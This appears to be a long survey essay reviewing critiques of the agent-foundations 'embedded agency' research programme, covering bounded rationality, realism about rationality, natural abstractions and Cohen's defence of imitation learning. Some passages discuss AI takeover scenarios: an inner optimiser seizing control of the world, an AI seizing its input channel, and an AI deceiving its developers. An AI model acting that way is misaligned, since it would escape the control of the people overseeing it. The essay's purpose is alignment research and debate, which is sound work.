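Later work has distinguished the two meanings. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, studies embeddedness without a limit on computing power. The post is part of the sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, in which Wyeth takes nearly the opposite approach to nostalgebraist's. Wyeth wants to state the limitations that people informally attribute to AIXI exactly, within AIXI's own theory, and expects that many of them can be repaired there or will never arise in practice.

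### Theories with the same limits as their agents

Nostalgebraist thought a theory meant to guide embedded agents would have to share the agents' constraints, which would make it "a very different sort of thing". He did not say what such a theory would look like, but several people have tried to build one.

The best-known attempt is much older than the sequence: Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, he wanted to replace the perfect rationality assumed in economic theory with behaviour that is possible given the information and computing capacity organisms have. One of his proposals was to accept the first option that is good enough. A limited agent can follow this rule, but Simon gave up the claim that the agent does the best possible thing.

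Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, tries to keep more of the Bayesian theory while making it fit more realistic agents. He uses computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies which operations on real numbers a program can carry out. The theory's advice then falls inside S, if S contains everything that a program can do. But a program may need longer than the age of the universe to finish, so for a real machine S is much smaller. Putnam's argument also implies that an agent with computable beliefs cannot learn some computable patterns.

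A third approach, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called bounded optimality in the 1990s, is to look for the program that performs best on a particular machine. That program is in S by definition, and its designer searches S beforehand, so the program doesn't have to. This answers nostalgebraist better than most of the replies he received, but it works only when the designer can find the best program or prove that some program comes close, which nobody can do for most interesting tasks.

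His argument therefore counts against answering the sequence's questions with an ideal whose authority comes from searching through everything its users could do, but it gives no reason to drop the questions. Demski and Garrabrant had asked what it means to optimize realistic goals in physical environments and, broadly, how this works. Nostalgebraist accepted their premise that a real agent cannot step outside the world to think, and used it to reject the kind of theory they hoped for.

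Some of the partial results in the sequence already avoid his objection. For example, a limited agent can follow the quantilizer's rule, which is to pick at random from the best options in a trusted set. An agent that picks from the best 1% provably does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as one that picks from the whole set. This proof applies to the agent that somebody builds and doesn't require comparing it with a perfect one.

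## Richard Ngo's doubt that an exact theory of agency exists

Richard Ngo's doubt was broader than nostalgebraist's objection to ideal theories that no real agent can follow. In "Realism about rationality" (September 2018), he questioned whether intelligence has a simple, exact theory at all. The essay appeared a month before the sequence, so it was not a reply to Demski and Garrabrant, but Ngo wrote that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to the mindset he was describing.

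### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compares momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo doesn't think such an equation exists. An animal's fitness depends on its genes, body and surroundings, so a full formula would have to describe them all.

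Ngo calls the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it tend to think, for example, that there is an ideal decision theory, or that the evidence determines how strongly a reasoner should believe something, even if its computing power is limited. Ngo does not say that all such ideas are false. He is optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less so about intelligence, because human brains and neural networks are both messy. He doesn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful description of intelligence because it relies on brute force, just as he wouldn't count physics as such a description of biology.

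The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo said that he could accept some contradictions among his moral intuitions. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and accepting that as an axiom. The friend added that a vastly more intelligent version of Ngo could not think properly with such a contradiction. Ngo answered that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up. A much smarter agent could still be a loose collection of parts that has "beliefs" only in a rough sense.

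Ngo's doubt is a more specific version of the complaint that the sequence is too abstract. Every theory leaves out details. An astronomer can ignore a planet's mountains when calculating its path because they make almost no difference, but a biologist who ignored an animal's teeth and diet would miss much of what keeps it alive. Demski and Garrabrant describe Emmy without saying how she learns or what she wants. These omissions are harmless if agency is like momentum, but if it is like fitness, a theory of Emmy could be true and still reveal little about any particular agent.

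Vanessa Kosoy thought the comparison was wrong even about biology. Fitness is the expected number of descendants, and biologists use it in mathematical theories. Another commenter mentioned the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population. For a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 for animals with the trait and 0 for the others, *w* is an animal's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half the animals have the trait and produce three offspring each, while the rest produce one. The average is two offspring and the covariance is 0.5, so the share with the trait rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

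The equation is exact for any species, but it doesn't explain why the first group had three offspring. Ngo wanted that kind of explanation for intelligence. He replied to Kosoy that people could also define intelligence as average performance on a wide range of tasks, without learning how anything performs well.

Another reader supported Ngo with an example from computer science. The ordinary way to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Other methods take about *n*²·⁸ or *n*²·⁴ steps, but the faster ones are more complicated, so a better algorithm need not be simpler. Kosoy thought two possibilities were likely. There might be a best exponent, reached by an algorithm that people can understand and prove optimal, or the algorithms might become more complicated without limit as they improve, and people could prove that. A simple theory could therefore describe what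 agents in general can do, even if every good agent is messy.

### Was this the real disagreement?

Ngo's essay strongly divided readers. In the 2018 vote, one voter spent 465 of 500 points against it. A reader wondered if this was an accident, but a reply under Pace's results explained that the site limited how far it would scale up a simple "No", so the voter must have chosen the number deliberately. The essay also received at least five positive votes, as did every other post in the vote.

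One supporter recommended the essay because it gave a short name to a common disagreement with MIRI. Demski rejected that description in a review. He thought the essay attacked a straw man, and that becoming a firm anti-realist would hardly change his opinion of MIRI's research. He had already said that he did not believe in "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people use words like "rationality" to describe.

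Demski thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he saw this as a reason to look for a theory. Biologists had seen similarities across very different animals, and Darwin's theory explained them without giving an exact formula for any animal's fitness. Demski wanted a theory that would do the same for agents.

Ngo found the review helpful and restated his doubt. He now distinguished between understanding how something works and understanding what it is. For example, people learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Ngo accepted that MIRI was trying to find out what intelligence is, but he doubted that studying perfect rationality was a good way to do it. Nobody discovered evolution by imagining a perfectly fit animal that lived forever and had infinitely many offspring, and Ngo doubted that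 "perfect fitness" even makes sense.

Demski agreed that agent foundations might have overemphasized perfect rationality, and his own recent work was moving away from it. But he disagreed that logical induction was an example, because its purpose was to describe reasoners with limited computing power. He said MIRI had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to "drag it down to Earth". Ngo replied that this would not get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory began with gambling and now helps statisticians.

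Shah, unlike Demski, thought realism was important. It was the best argument he could find for MIRI's approach, because he could not see how an inexact theory would affect real AI systems. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer must be reliable enough that people working on the next one can forget about it. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python does not have to think about the circuits that do the addition. Inexact theories can still explain things close to their subject, as evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But Shah doubted that anyone could build two or more layers on top of such a theory.

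Small errors add up. If each of ten layers works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will work only 35% of the time. If each works 99.9% of the time, all ten will work 99% of the time. One commenter replied that engineers can allow for some failures, as when they design a computer to keep working after some of its transistors fail. They can do this only if they know roughly what failures to expect.

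Demski accepted Shah's description of the disagreement as being about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in this way. Shah guessed that it could not, and expected Demski to guess the opposite.

### Rice's three cases for MIRI's research

Issa Rice tried to sort out these arguments in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (June 2020). HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", another name for MIRI's theoretical research. Rice found three possible reasons why someone might think this research is the most important technical work in alignment.

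One argument for the research is that it could make people less confused about subjects such as counterfactuals, which would help developers predict and fix safety problems. This argument does not require an exact theory. Rice thought it matched much of what MIRI's staff had said, including some examples of deconfusion that contained no mathematics. To rebut it, critics have to show that an inexact theory would not help enough, or that other research would clear up the confusion better.

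Ngo and Shah both accepted some of this case. In a comment under Rice's post, Ngo said he was very excited about work that reduces confusion, but wanted it to use more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. Shah was glad that researchers had cleared up the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, because that idea is directly about AI safety. But he thought most of MIRI's theoretical work was further removed from the systems people would build.

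A more ambitious reason for the research is that MIRI might find an exact theory of rationality and use it to design an AI from the ground up. The theory could also help people predict roughly what other AI systems would do. Ngo doubted that this theory existed. Daniel Dewey doubted that it would be usable, because applying it might take too much computation, and he noted that AIXI did not seem to have helped with real systems. In the notes *Something like realism about rationality*, Rice suggests that Ngo thought the theory impossible while Shah thought it would not help. This overstates their disagreement, since Shah also doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be exact enough.

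The most ambitious reason is that researchers might find a theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent, even one that its developers had trained without understanding it. Rice doubted that MIRI was aiming for this, but John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, commented that he was and that he expected the problem to be solvable. Kosoy thought this goal too ambitious because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A theory limited to agents of a suitable design could avoid this problem.

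Rice combined the three reasons into one formula. MIRI's research deserves priority if

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

A means that direct work on making machine-learning systems safe is unpromising. B means that even an inexact theory would help align AI. C means that researchers can find an exact theory of rationality, and D means that they can use it to align AI. E means that they can find a theory that predicts how any agent behaves.

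Ngo's doubt counts against C and E but not against B, so MIRI's research could still deserve priority if he was right. Demski's comparison with evolution supports B. But B is too weak for its role in the formula, because an inexact theory might help a little and still be less useful than the research in cognitive science that Ngo preferred. B should be the claim that MIRI's way of looking for a theory would help more than the alternatives.

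A commenter under Rice's post suggested a different reason to work on agent foundations. The commenter argued that mainstream AI researchers will solve some of the necessary problems anyway, so safety researchers should look for the smallest set of extra results that would make advanced AI safe. Agent foundations might be the best place to begin, even if it could not produce the whole set or a complete design for an AI.

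David Manheim, another commenter, disagreed with Rice's claim that exact theories are the ones that survive several layers of abstraction. He thought the important thing was knowing how wrong a theory is. Economists can do more with a false model that treats people as perfectly rational, because they can begin to measure the model's errors, than with a more realistic model whose errors they can't measure. Manheim later helped turn the post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), which calls this research "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety.

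### Theorems without experiments

Researchers who hope for an exact theory still need a way to tell whether they have found the right one. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the field as "not really math, not really science". It studies something real, but almost entirely by proving theorems. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help. In August 2025, Altair wrote that powerful agents did not yet exist and that current AI models did not show the behaviour in question. Altair thought researchers already had enough information about agents and needed to understand it.

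Altair hopes to follow the example of computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate. Alan Turing worked out much of it in 1936, and according to Altair he was trying to help people build better computers. One reader replied that Turing designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics, which asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for any statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. Another had the impression that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of the theory, not the other way round. Altair admitted not being very confident about the history. Turing's work shows that a theory can be useful for machines nobody has built yet, but he had an exact question to answer, while agent foundations researchers are still looking for one.

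In the longest reply, a reader argued that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. This reader thought computation might be unusual in having such a neat theory, and saw no reason to trust a theory of agents about future AI if it explained nothing about people or existing AI models. Another reader cited successes that began as pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The first reader answered that scientists had accepted such ideas only after testing them.

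Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, the attempt to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. In his view, both fields had chosen subjects that nobody could test, extremely high energies in string theory and idealized superintelligent systems in agent foundations. Altair called this a misconception and described the goal as a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell replied that he had been talking about the method, not the goal, and asked to see predictions.

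After more than three years of work, Altair still had no theory to test and thought it might take a few more years. This answers the charge that agent foundations is only about superintelligence, but not Showell's complaint that it had produced nothing to check. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that current models don't show the behaviour Altair wants to understand. Perhaps a finished theory would apply to current models even though experiments on them wouldn't help anyone find it, but Altair would have to explain why.

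Cole Wyeth offered one prediction, which an experiment apparently confirmed. He had expected language models to be fairly good at predicting data from Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs without extra training. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". The experiment tested the theory behind AIXI on existing systems, so it supports a theory of agents separate from their environment, like Alexei. It doesn't support a theory of embedded agents like Emmy, because a model can predict the next symbol in a string without reasoning about a world that contains the model.

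Ngo said in the discussion that he had changed his mind and now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, although he would have to reread his essay to know how close. He thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. A post on his shortform page contains a related claim, that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence about economies and societies can improve technical work on alignment.

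Some people inside agent foundations shared Ngo's earlier doubt. *We are confused about agency*, whose writer is deeply involved in the field, compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms. The writer does not expect a very clean theory of agents with limited computing power. One critic replied that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited ones as the limits disappear. The writer answered that this describes what a clean theory would be like but does not show that one exists. The answer is correct. The two series for π also have the same limit, but knowing that limit does not tell anyone how they behave after five terms.

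### Is agency a single thing?

In "Agency is not a natural kind", the philosopher SJ Beard thinks agency is a useful concept that people have constructed. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, not just what people find useful. Gold is a standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons. Weeds are not a natural kind, because what counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want. In Beard's view, treating agency as a natural kind encourages people to think that a "real" agent maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for every outcome, and that humans and current AI systems are imperfect versions of one.

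The best-known reason to expect agents to become utility maximizers is that other agents could exploit them if they didn't. A good writer who has no preference between writing and law might agree to become a lawyer, and then agree to return to writing in a slightly worse job. Each change seems acceptable, but she ends up worse off. Beard's solution is for her to refuse any change that isn't a definite improvement, which avoids the loss without requiring her to rank writing against law. Someone could still describe her as maximizing something, but Beard points out that this is true of almost any behaviour.

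One reader objected that a concept may count as a natural kind simply because it is useful in science, and that agency would then qualify as well as many concepts in biology do. He also thought utility maximization was not central to agency. Beard partly accepted both points and suggested that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Another reader argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any animal that can sense, move and handle things, but agreed that the perfectly rational utility maximizer is a drastic simplification. A third pointed out that companies have strong economic reasons to build AI that pursues goals, so safety researchers have to study such systems whether or not agency is a natural kind.

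Beard's objection is stronger against the idea that every advanced AI will maximize a utility function than against the sequence. Beard prefers to explain agency as built up from simpler processes, such as keeping a boundary and modelling oneself. Demski and Garrabrant start from a similar picture, since Emmy is made of parts and has no fixed boundary. They could answer their questions without sharply distinguishing agents from everything else.

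A commenter with a background in philosophy made a more sweeping objection. Attempts at a general theory of agency usually place people, animals and chess computers on one continuum, but the commenter believed that human intelligence and autonomy are different in kind. Many philosophers think that accepting this means giving up the view that physics, mathematics and logic can explain everything in nature. If the commenter is right, no single theory could fully explain both people and machines. But a theory could still cover problems that both can face, such as being too small to hold a complete model of the world or failing to predict a rival who is predicting them, even if it left human autonomy unexplained.

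### What an inexact theory could do

An inexact theory would meet some of the sequence's aims better than others. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to correct ideas about agency that fail once the agent is part of its world, and they could do this without exact predictions. Darwin changed how biologists explained living things even though he had no exact measure of fitness and did not know how inheritance worked.

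Robust delegation is more demanding. Suppose a theory gives each new version of an AI a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals. If the risks are independent, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 versions. Testing each version might catch some failures, but the Embedded Agency sequence explains why good behaviour in tests cannot guarantee good behaviour later.

Still, a theory could be exact about safety without being exact about everything an agent does. Demski noted that computer security doesn't usually require an exact model of attackers. Engineers look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely. Kosoy gave the example of cryptography, where researchers have shown that many methods are secure if a few mathematical conjectures are true.

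In a comment under Rice's post, Kosoy described three levels of assurance. The best would be a practical algorithm with a proof that it was aligned, or at least solid theory and evidence. The next would be a proof for an impractical algorithm, with evidence that a practical version was just as safe. The least demanding would be enough theory to describe every way the system might fail, with informal arguments that it would avoid those failures. This last level requires exact descriptions of the failures, though not exact predictions of what the AI will do. Demski and Garrabrant mostly had examples of failures rather than exact descriptions.

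Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about agent foundations, because they were about the AI system people would eventually build. Kosoy answered that the two kinds of work overlap. For example, an AI might need a theory of counterfactuals to translate its user's knowledge from the user's point of view to its own, so that it can use that knowledge.

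## John Wentworth's use of the framing to study existing agents

John Wentworth accepted the sequence's list of problems but proposed a different place to start. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019), he claimed that most of the problems reduce to the question of how a small system can hold a useful summary of a large one. If researchers solved that, he expected solutions to the others to "probably just drop out naturally". He offered this as an intuition, without trying to prove it.

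### Two reductions

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information while keeping enough to make reliable predictions about something. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and the width of the streets, but people can still use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Met.

The reduction is easiest to follow for embedded world-models. An agent's map of the world has to be smaller than the world, so the agent needs to know what it can leave out and still answer some questions correctly. Wentworth divides this into narrower problems, such as working out which questions a given map can answer, or how to use two maps together, as builders do when they check maps of the streets and the water mains before digging. Another is how to translate a question from one map to another, which an agent in an ontological crisis must do to carry its goals over to a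 new picture of the world.

Maps are harder to analyze when they affect what they describe. Wentworth's example is a traffic app whose users all rush to the road it recommends. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If the app tells everyone that one road will take 10 minutes, they all choose it and the trip takes 20. If the app assigns each driver a road at random, about 500 take each road, and a forecast of 15 minutes is accurate. Wentworth thought randomizing was natural here, and hoped that a theory of ordinary maps would show what the goal should be for maps like this one.

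Demski doubted in the comments that the theory would carry over so easily, because a map can make its own predictions come true. If drivers always followed the app's directions, it could send all 1,000 down one road, forecast 20 minutes and be exactly right, although everyone would lose five minutes. Judging the app on accuracy alone would not favor the better forecast.

Wentworth's approach to decision theory starts from the fact that an agent uses its map to compare possible actions. The map must therefore show causes and effects, and a change made on the map must correspond to a change in the world. The agent also has to find the parts of the map that its own choice controls. Pearl's method for counterfactuals requires someone to mark those parts beforehand, and Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction to explain how an agent could mark them itself. He postpones the question of how an agent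 should treat copies of itself, and with it the cases Garrabrant had used to show that the five-and-ten problem has no easy solution.

Wentworth called robust delegation "hard mode", since the agent has to reason about changing the process that makes its maps. Demski objected to putting it off because he considered it central, seeing an AI catastrophe as a failure of delegation more than of decision theory. He also argued that nobody can expect an agent with limited computing power to get any particular decision right, so a theory should describe how such agents improve over time. Wentworth agreed that a full theory would have to do this, but pointed out that people knew what cats wanted long before they knew about evolution. Demski replied that cats don't get everything right the first time either, but encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

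Another commenter recalled research on games with hidden information, which typically finds that making the best simplified version of a game takes at least as much computation as solving the game. If this is true of abstraction in general, an agent with limited computing power cannot make the best map and will have to use one that takes less computation. Wentworth said he would look into it.

### Ideal agents and existing agents

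In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (September 2019), Wentworth traced many of his disagreements with Demski to the difference between aiming to design an artificial agent and aiming to describe agents that already exist, such as bacteria, markets and people.

A designer needs to find only one design with the desired properties, which should be as strong as possible even if most agents lack them. Someone describing existing agents needs to show that every system with certain realistic properties must also have some particular structure. The properties can be weak, but the result must cover many agents. Logical induction is a major success for designers, but it explains little about a bacterium, which probably contains no logical inductor.

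Wentworth had the impression that most of MIRI's embedded agency researchers were interested in designing agents. He wanted to describe existing ones, but thought the best outcomes would require both design and description. An AI has to identify what people want, which requires a description of people as agents. It must then keep pursuing those goals as it copies and modifies itself, which is a design problem. His approach also avoids nostalgebraist's objection to ideal theories, since describing bacteria does not require anyone to perform a search that no agent can run.

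Theorists can also test their ideas on existing agents. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar, and in *The Plan* (2023) Wentworth describes an experiment on a mathematical model of how they move towards or away from chemicals. He searched the model's equations for a naive Bayes model, a simple set of probabilistic beliefs in which each clue is independent of the others once the cause is known. A clear result would have shown what the bacterium, in effect, believes about its surroundings. But his definition left the answer badly underspecified, and the calculation was extremely unstable.

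Wentworth concluded from a single test that his very simple definition had left out something people rely on when they think of a thing as an agent. One candidate is the requirement that the variables in an agent's model correspond to real things around it.

### People as embedded agents

Wentworth applied the framing to people in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (December 2019). He argued that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties in specifying human values are versions of the problems described in the Embedded Agency sequence.

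Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants from what they type. The AI might seize the keyboard, or a cat might walk across it. A filter that removes the cat's typing might also remove something confusing but important that the person typed. Voice recognition would be only slightly better. He argues that no physical channel carries everything a person expresses and nothing else, so an AI cannot solve the problem by being uncertain about which channel is the right one.

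People also change their own values. An AI could ignore decisions that people make while drunk, but people often drink to lower their inhibitions, so the AI would be overriding a choice they made when sober. People also have parts that want different things, as when someone keeps playing a trivial game while wishing they were working. Designers can try to build an AI whose parts agree, but to do the same for a person, they would first have to decide which part has the person's true values.

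In his reply, Shah agreed that many problems in learning human values come from people being embedded agents, and that progress on embedded agency would help anyone trying to formalize those values. But he doubted that anyone needed to formalize them. He expected developers to build AI with common sense, because most useful tasks require it, and thought common sense already handles most or all of Wentworth's examples.

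Two problems would remain. Developers would have to make sure that the AI used common sense when interpreting instructions, which Shah thought they would probably manage. They would also have to make sure that it wasn't deceiving them, but he considered this mostly separate from embeddedness and thought people could detect deception in the cases that arose in practice, even if they couldn't prove theorems about it.

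Wentworth answered that people can know how to solve these problems without knowing how to build the solution into an AI. Shah thought machine learning could build it in, since toddlers often take words too literally and later learn not to, and common sense helps with prediction. For example, someone who hears that a restaurant handed over "a million packets of hot sauce" will guess the true number better if they know how people exaggerate.

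Wentworth then returned to the keyboard example, arguing that an AI whose objective is defined by keyboard input has no reason to treat input from a person differently from input from a cat, however well it understands the difference. Shah agreed, but hoped that developers would train AI to follow instructions instead of giving it such an objective. Wentworth objected that if the training data comes from people typing, the most accurate policy is to simulate a person at a keyboard, which would reproduce all the original problems.

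Shah accepted that the most accurate policy would fail, but he predicted that training would not produce it, because predicting what a person wants is much easier than simulating the person and the room. He called this an empirical prediction, said it was not a good solution on paper, and did not expect it to hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. Wentworth agreed with all of this, which narrowed their dispute to whether developers should rely on a method that might work when nobody could know in advance that it would.

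### The case for exact concepts

Wentworth argued against relying on such methods in *Why Agent Foundations?* (March 2022). He considers a plan in which people label an AI's behaviour good or bad and developers train it to do what was labelled good. The labellers may approve of things that only look good, or the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. In both cases the AI's behaviour looks fine at first, but by Goodhart's law the problem becomes serious when a powerful system optimizes hard for the wrong thing.

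His remedy is to find "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture what people mean under heavy optimization. He gives the example of engineers who want to stop a machine leaking a secret signal *X* through its radio emissions, *Y*. They might make sure that the two have no correlation, but that isn't enough. If *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *Y* is *X*², the correlation is zero, yet *Y* reveals whether *X* is 0. A better measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*:

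I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H is uncertainty measured in bits, and the leak is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. If the engineers reduce the mutual information to zero, no analysis of the radio signal will reveal anything about the secret.

The example shows that Goodhart's law can be avoided in some cases. It does not show that human values, or even a reliable way of pointing to them, have a definition this exact. Ngo's doubt about theories of agency applies here too. The engineers' guarantee also covers only the radio signal. A spy could measure the machine's power consumption instead, because the machine, like the person at the keyboard, has no single output channel.

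Wentworth admits that developers might find a successful method by luck. Competition and sellers' reputations, for example, helped buyers get good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. He put the chance that ordinary training and correction would align AI at roughly 10%. He worries that without a theory, developers would not know which parts of their method mattered and might discover a mistake too late.

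### A theorem about shared concepts

The programme's main mathematical result concerns translation between maps. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

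Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first equation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can't learn anything more about one observation from the other. The second means that she can work out Λ from either observation alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated pieces of a gas at equilibrium, because she can work out the temperature from either piece and the pieces share no other information.

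If Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's variable, as long as his variable also accounts for everything the observations share. Each observation reveals Λ, so Λ is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ on their own, because Bob could use the whole of either one as his variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if the conditions nearly hold, the translation nearly works.

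This is an exact answer to part of the problem of ontological crises. If a robot's goals are about natural latents, a new theory that makes the same predictions and meets the condition on Bob's variable will still contain those latents. But natural latents do not always exist, and Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide up what they observe. The theorem also assumes observers who never act and whose predictions change nothing, so it covers Wentworth's ordinary maps but not the traffic app or an agent choosing between two notes.

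### How far the programme has come

Wentworth's plan for aligning AI starts with a theory of abstraction good enough to let researchers reliably read an AI's internal concepts. They would then look among those concepts for a suitable goal and redirect the AI's search towards it. This is a more practical answer to Wei Dai's question than Bensinger's, because it could apply to networks that developers have already trained and does not require a replacement for gradient descent. But it assumes that a trained AI will contain a general search process that researchers can redirect.

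Progress along this route has been slow. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results, but criticized the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. From late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would alter natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor did not work very well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because they had learned little from it.

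In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says the next one is still unknown. The theory can help identify which variables belong in a summary, such as the energy and volume of a gas, but it is little help in finding the laws that connect them or the best way to represent them. He understands even less about how a trained network stores what it has learned about the world.

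Several readers thought even this was too optimistic. One argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not share them. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. This reader also thought values are spread too widely through a mind for a small edit to replace them. A third disagreed about the edit, because people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests planning is largely separate from goals, at least for short periods.

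Wentworth has a sequence of steps and ways to test some of them, which answers the charge that the framing offers no path. He has not shown that these steps lead to aligned AI. After six years, he had an exact result about the simplest kind of map but no method that worked on a real network. He had also not returned to the self-referential problems that he had expected a theory of abstraction to make easier.

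## Michael Cohen's defence of separate inputs and outputs

Wentworth argued that no physical channel carries everything a person expresses and nothing else. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, agrees that the world itself has no inputs or outputs. But he thinks an agent must have them in its *model* of the world to make any choice, and that Demski and Garrabrant are wrong to treat this as an error.

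In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, written for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews contest in 2023, Cohen considers imitation learners, which are programs trained to copy what people do. He argues that no person has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a program that did this would be imitating people very poorly. He also answers six arguments that imitation learners would be deadly anyway.

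One of these came from Yudkowsky in 2008. A very good predictor might contain a part that chooses what to compute next, and this part might seize control of the world to make the predictions more accurate. Cohen replies that this part has to model how its choices affect the computation around it, and also has to model Earth in detail because it is predicting people who live there. But it has never observed its choices affecting Earth, and it can predict well without modelling any such effect. A model that omits the effect is simpler, so training will probably produce that one, and a part whose model gives it no way to affect Earth won't try to take it over.

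An obvious objection is that the computer is on Earth, so a good model of Earth would already include the effects of the computer's choices. Cohen's answer is his case against the sequence.

### The argument

It can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. To choose between actions, an agent must work out what would follow from each, including those it won't take.
2. The world contains only the action the agent does take, so even a perfect description of the world leaves out what the others would have led to.
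3. The agent therefore needs a function that covers every action it considers. Actions can be inputs to this function. Alternatively, the function can output probabilities for actions and observations together, and the agent can look at the cases that contain a particular action.
4. The physics inside the model does not determine how actions enter it, so the model needs an extra rule.
5. The extra rule does no harm, since many successful models have one.

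Cohen concludes that separate inputs and outputs are not a mistake that a better understanding of embeddedness would correct. He revised the essay with Hutter, who proposed AIXI, and they published it in *AI Magazine* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). In the revision, they write that world-models "can and must have inputs and outputs".

The contest essay named Demski and Garrabrant among the people who seemed to want models without inputs or outputs. It also treated their failure to produce a fully formal proposal as some evidence that nobody could. The revision leaves out both remarks. The second was a weak argument, because researchers can also fail to solve a problem that is hard but solvable.

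Cohen and Hutter conclude that imitation learners pose little risk, while agents that plan over the long term to achieve a goal pose much more. They want regulators to restrict long-term planners without burdening imitation learners. But developers train current language models with rewards as well as by imitation, and add a penalty for straying too far from an imitative base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can fail.

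### A robot that can damage itself

A commenter on the sequence had made a related complaint in 2018, arguing that computable versions of AIXI already cover the embedded case and that the sequence confuses the definition of an agent with its implementation. A computable version can run on a machine inside its world, but its model might still treat its decisions as coming from outside that world. This could matter if the world can damage the machine.

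Suppose a robot's program closely approximates AIXI and runs on a computer in the robot's workshop. The program receives camera images and rewards, and sends commands to an arm. The program's model has clearly defined inputs and outputs, but the arm is strong enough to drop an anvil on the computer.

The robot can learn to avoid many kinds of damage. If its rewards fall whenever the arm gets too hot, it will keep the arm away from heat, even if it doesn't know the arm is part of its body. Hutter has long insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, arguing that people believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls and mostly managed fine. One critic replied that people also feel pain, and that those who can't feel it sometimes injure themselves fatally. Engineers could give the robot something like pain by lowering its reward when it is in danger.

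They could also tamper harmlessly with its computer, so that the arm sometimes moves left when the program chose right. The obvious way to extend AIXI to this situation treats every recorded action as given, without checking whether the program chose it. A robot designed this way would learn nothing about its computer from the tampering. Wyeth has proposed a version that works out what it would have chosen and can compare this with the movement it sees. It could discover that tampering with the computer changes the arm's movements, and infer that crushing the computer would be worse.

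But the robot cannot learn from its own destruction. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point at which it stops receiving observations and can no longer act. Some of AIXI's hypotheses leave some probability that no further observation will arrive, and AIXI in effect treats all reward after that point as zero. It can therefore take death into account without a model of its own hardware, which supports Cohen.

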